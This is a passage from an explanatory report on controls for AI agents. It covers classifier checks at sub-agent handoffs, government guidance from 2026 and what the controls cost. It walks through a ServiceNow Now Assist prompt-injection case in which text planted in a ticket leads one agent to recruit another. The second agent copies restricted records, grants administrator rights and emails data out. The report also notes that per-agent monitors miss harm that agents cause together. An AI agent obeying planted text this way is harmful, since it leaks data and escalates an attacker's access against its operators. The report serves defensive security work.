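Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy organisation, argued in a submission to NIST that even if every component is certified separately, the agents in a system can cause harm together while each follows its rules. It added that monitoring each agent separately can't detect this, however thorough the monitoring. The folder example supports this claim for monitors that don't share information, but labels passed between agents would let a monitor catch some of these cases.

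### When one agent instructs another

When a planning agent hands part of its task to a sub-agent, its instructions arrive where the sub-agent would normally receive a user's request. As Anthropic points out, any task handed over this way looks fully authorised to the classifier that monitors the sub-agent. If the purchasing agent told a sub-agent to complete the supplier's compatibility check, nothing in the classifier's input would show that the employee never asked for the check.

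Claude Code therefore runs its classifier at both ends of the handoff:

- **At delegation**, the classifier checks whether the task came from the user or was the agent's own idea, and can refuse to let it go ahead.
- **On return**, the classifier reviews everything the sub-agent did, in case text that it read had hijacked it partway through. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a warning to the results but still passes them to the main agent.

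The check at delegation is more useful for preventing leaks, because the supplier may already have the prices by the time the sub-agent returns. The sub-agent's tool calls also go through the usual checks while it works, so the return check is not the only protection after delegation. But a warning leaves the decision to the main agent, which may itself be hijacked. Anthropic's published error rates are for tool calls and don't show how often the handoff checks fail.

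Tests on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to run help desks and other internal services, show what can happen without such a check. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, set up two of the platform's Now Assist agents, one that summarises support tickets and another that can read and change records. Only an administrator could use them. He then created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read other people's, and, as that user, filed a ticket containing planted text. When the administrator used the agents on that ticket, the first agent recruited the second, which copied a restricted ticket's contents into the attacker's ticket. In other tests, the agents gave an attacker administrator rights and emailed records out of the system.

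Costello left ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on throughout. The agents ran with the administrator's rights because Now Assist by default uses the rights of whoever starts the interaction. Other default settings put agents on the same team and let them find each other.

According to The Hacker News (2025), ServiceNow replied that the system works as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. The reply is plausible because each feature did what its designers intended, but customers who keep the default settings get the risky combination without choosing it. AppOmni has an interest in the finding because it sells a product that monitors for this kind of attack, though ServiceNow confirmed to it that the behaviour was intended.

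AppOmni recommends human review for any tool that changes records or sends email, and putting agents with different duties on separate teams. In the main test, the restricted data never left the company, so a rule about outside recipients would have missed the leak. A list of permitted readers could have stopped it, because the attacker wasn't allowed to read the restricted ticket.

### Which controls for which actions

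Companies can choose controls based on whether an action is reversible, how sensitive its data is, or where the data is going. Each criterion works poorly on its own. Reversibility alone would send every delivery question to a person, because nobody can recall a message. Sensitivity alone would interrupt the agent whenever it opened a contract, even to write a comparison that only the employee will read. Destination alone would treat a delivery question and a page of competitors' prices the same way if both were going to the same recipient.

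Together, the three criteria separate the purchasing agent's actions fairly well:

| Action | Reversible? | Data | Recipient | Suitable controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the comparison for the employee | Yes | Confidential | Permitted reader | Permissions and a log |
| Ask about delivery | No | Not confidential | Approved supplier | Policy and score |
| Tell a supplier when its contract ends | No | From that supplier's contract | Permitted reader | Policy, score and approval |
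| Send a supplier its competitors' prices | No | Confidential | Not a permitted reader | Policy blocks it, with no option to approve |

The last action has no approval option because a hurried employee might agree to it. If the company had a good reason to share such prices, someone with authority over the policy could change it outside the agent's session.

Anthropic has moved auto mode in this direction. The classifier now has separate rules for secrets and for other confidential information. It also receives information about whether a repository is public or private, since the same command can be routine for a private repository and a leak for a public one. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier receives the repository's current state, which helps it judge what the user would lose.

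The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They say system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person must approve an action. Their examples of actions that need approval include deleting critical records and "network egress" (any data leaving the network). Taken literally, that would require approval for every delivery question, and frequent prompts may make people less careful.

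The agencies also suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and a person to approve high-stakes actions as well. Agreement between agents is weak evidence if they all run on the same model and receive the same text, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

### Official guidance in 2026

Government bodies broadly agree on using several controls. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend overlapping layers so that no single failure exposes the whole system. They call for controls at every point where information enters or leaves the system, and strict limits on handoffs between agents.

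NIST published ten design principles for agent identity and authorisation on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST considers guardrails insufficient on their own. To stop confused-deputy attacks, it recommends combining controlled delegation, least privilege, policies kept separate from the agent, and access decisions that follow fixed rules. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles.

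Outside experts have asked for similar controls. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) reviewed submissions to NIST and found that the most frequent requests included a policy layer with fixed rules, credentials with limited scope, and human oversight that depends on risk. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters that ordinary security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

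The main disagreement is over which tasks to give an agent. The May guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the purchasing agent's work with contracts. In July, Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". The May guidance also recommends gradually increasing an agent's access. Perhaps the agencies meant the strict limit to be temporary, but a company reading both documents can't tell when it may start using an agent for confidential work.

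Official documents also differ on whether hijacking belongs in guidance about agents that exceed their authority. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers agents that take significant actions without being instructed to. (US federal agencies now call AI "super intelligence" under a September executive order.) Its definition of a control incident excludes actions directed by an adversary, so actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. The May guidance, which NSA and CISA also helped write, treats prompt injection and an agent's own unexpected behaviour as parts of the same security problem.

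Distinguishing a hijacked agent from one that went too far on its own is more useful for investigating causes than for choosing controls. The October recommendations include least privilege and a monitored gateway that lets agents reach only listed addresses, which would restrict both kinds of agent.

More detailed US guidance is still being developed. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt NIST's standard catalogue of security controls to AI. In October, its versions for single agents and groups of agents were still proposals. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments open until 18 December.

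### What the controls cost

At the speeds reported in earlier sections, FORGE's monitor would check 100 tool calls in less than a tenth of a second, and a fast decision model would take about 12 seconds. A person would need about 55 minutes to read 100 well-designed approval prompts. This difference is a strong practical reason to run the automatic checks first and leave the person only a few decisions.

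Models that check actions also use tokens, the units of text by which developers usually charge. Anthropic describes the classifier's overhead as a small number of tokens per tool call and no longer charges subscribers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for it. The classifier's second stage can reuse almost all of the first stage's processing, which lowers its cost. Separating the planner from untrusted text can cost much more, as the estimates for FIDES showed.

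False alarms accumulate when a company adds controls. At auto mode's published false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a task with 100 harmless actions would have a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block if errors were independent. A second control with the same rate and unrelated errors would raise that chance to 55%. A new control can therefore block more legitimate work even if it catches hardly any additional leaks.

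Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, had at least one blocked action in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing down legitimate work, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct. Blocks are also more disruptive when nobody is there to help. Anthropic says that Claude Code normally turns to the user after repeated blocks, but in a background task it has to stop.

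Someone also has to maintain the rules. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but hard to maintain, because each new capability needs its own configuration. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an outdated list of permitted resources can give an agent more access than anyone intended. If the purchasing company stops dealing with a supplier and nobody updates the list, the agent can still send messages to that supplier's portal.
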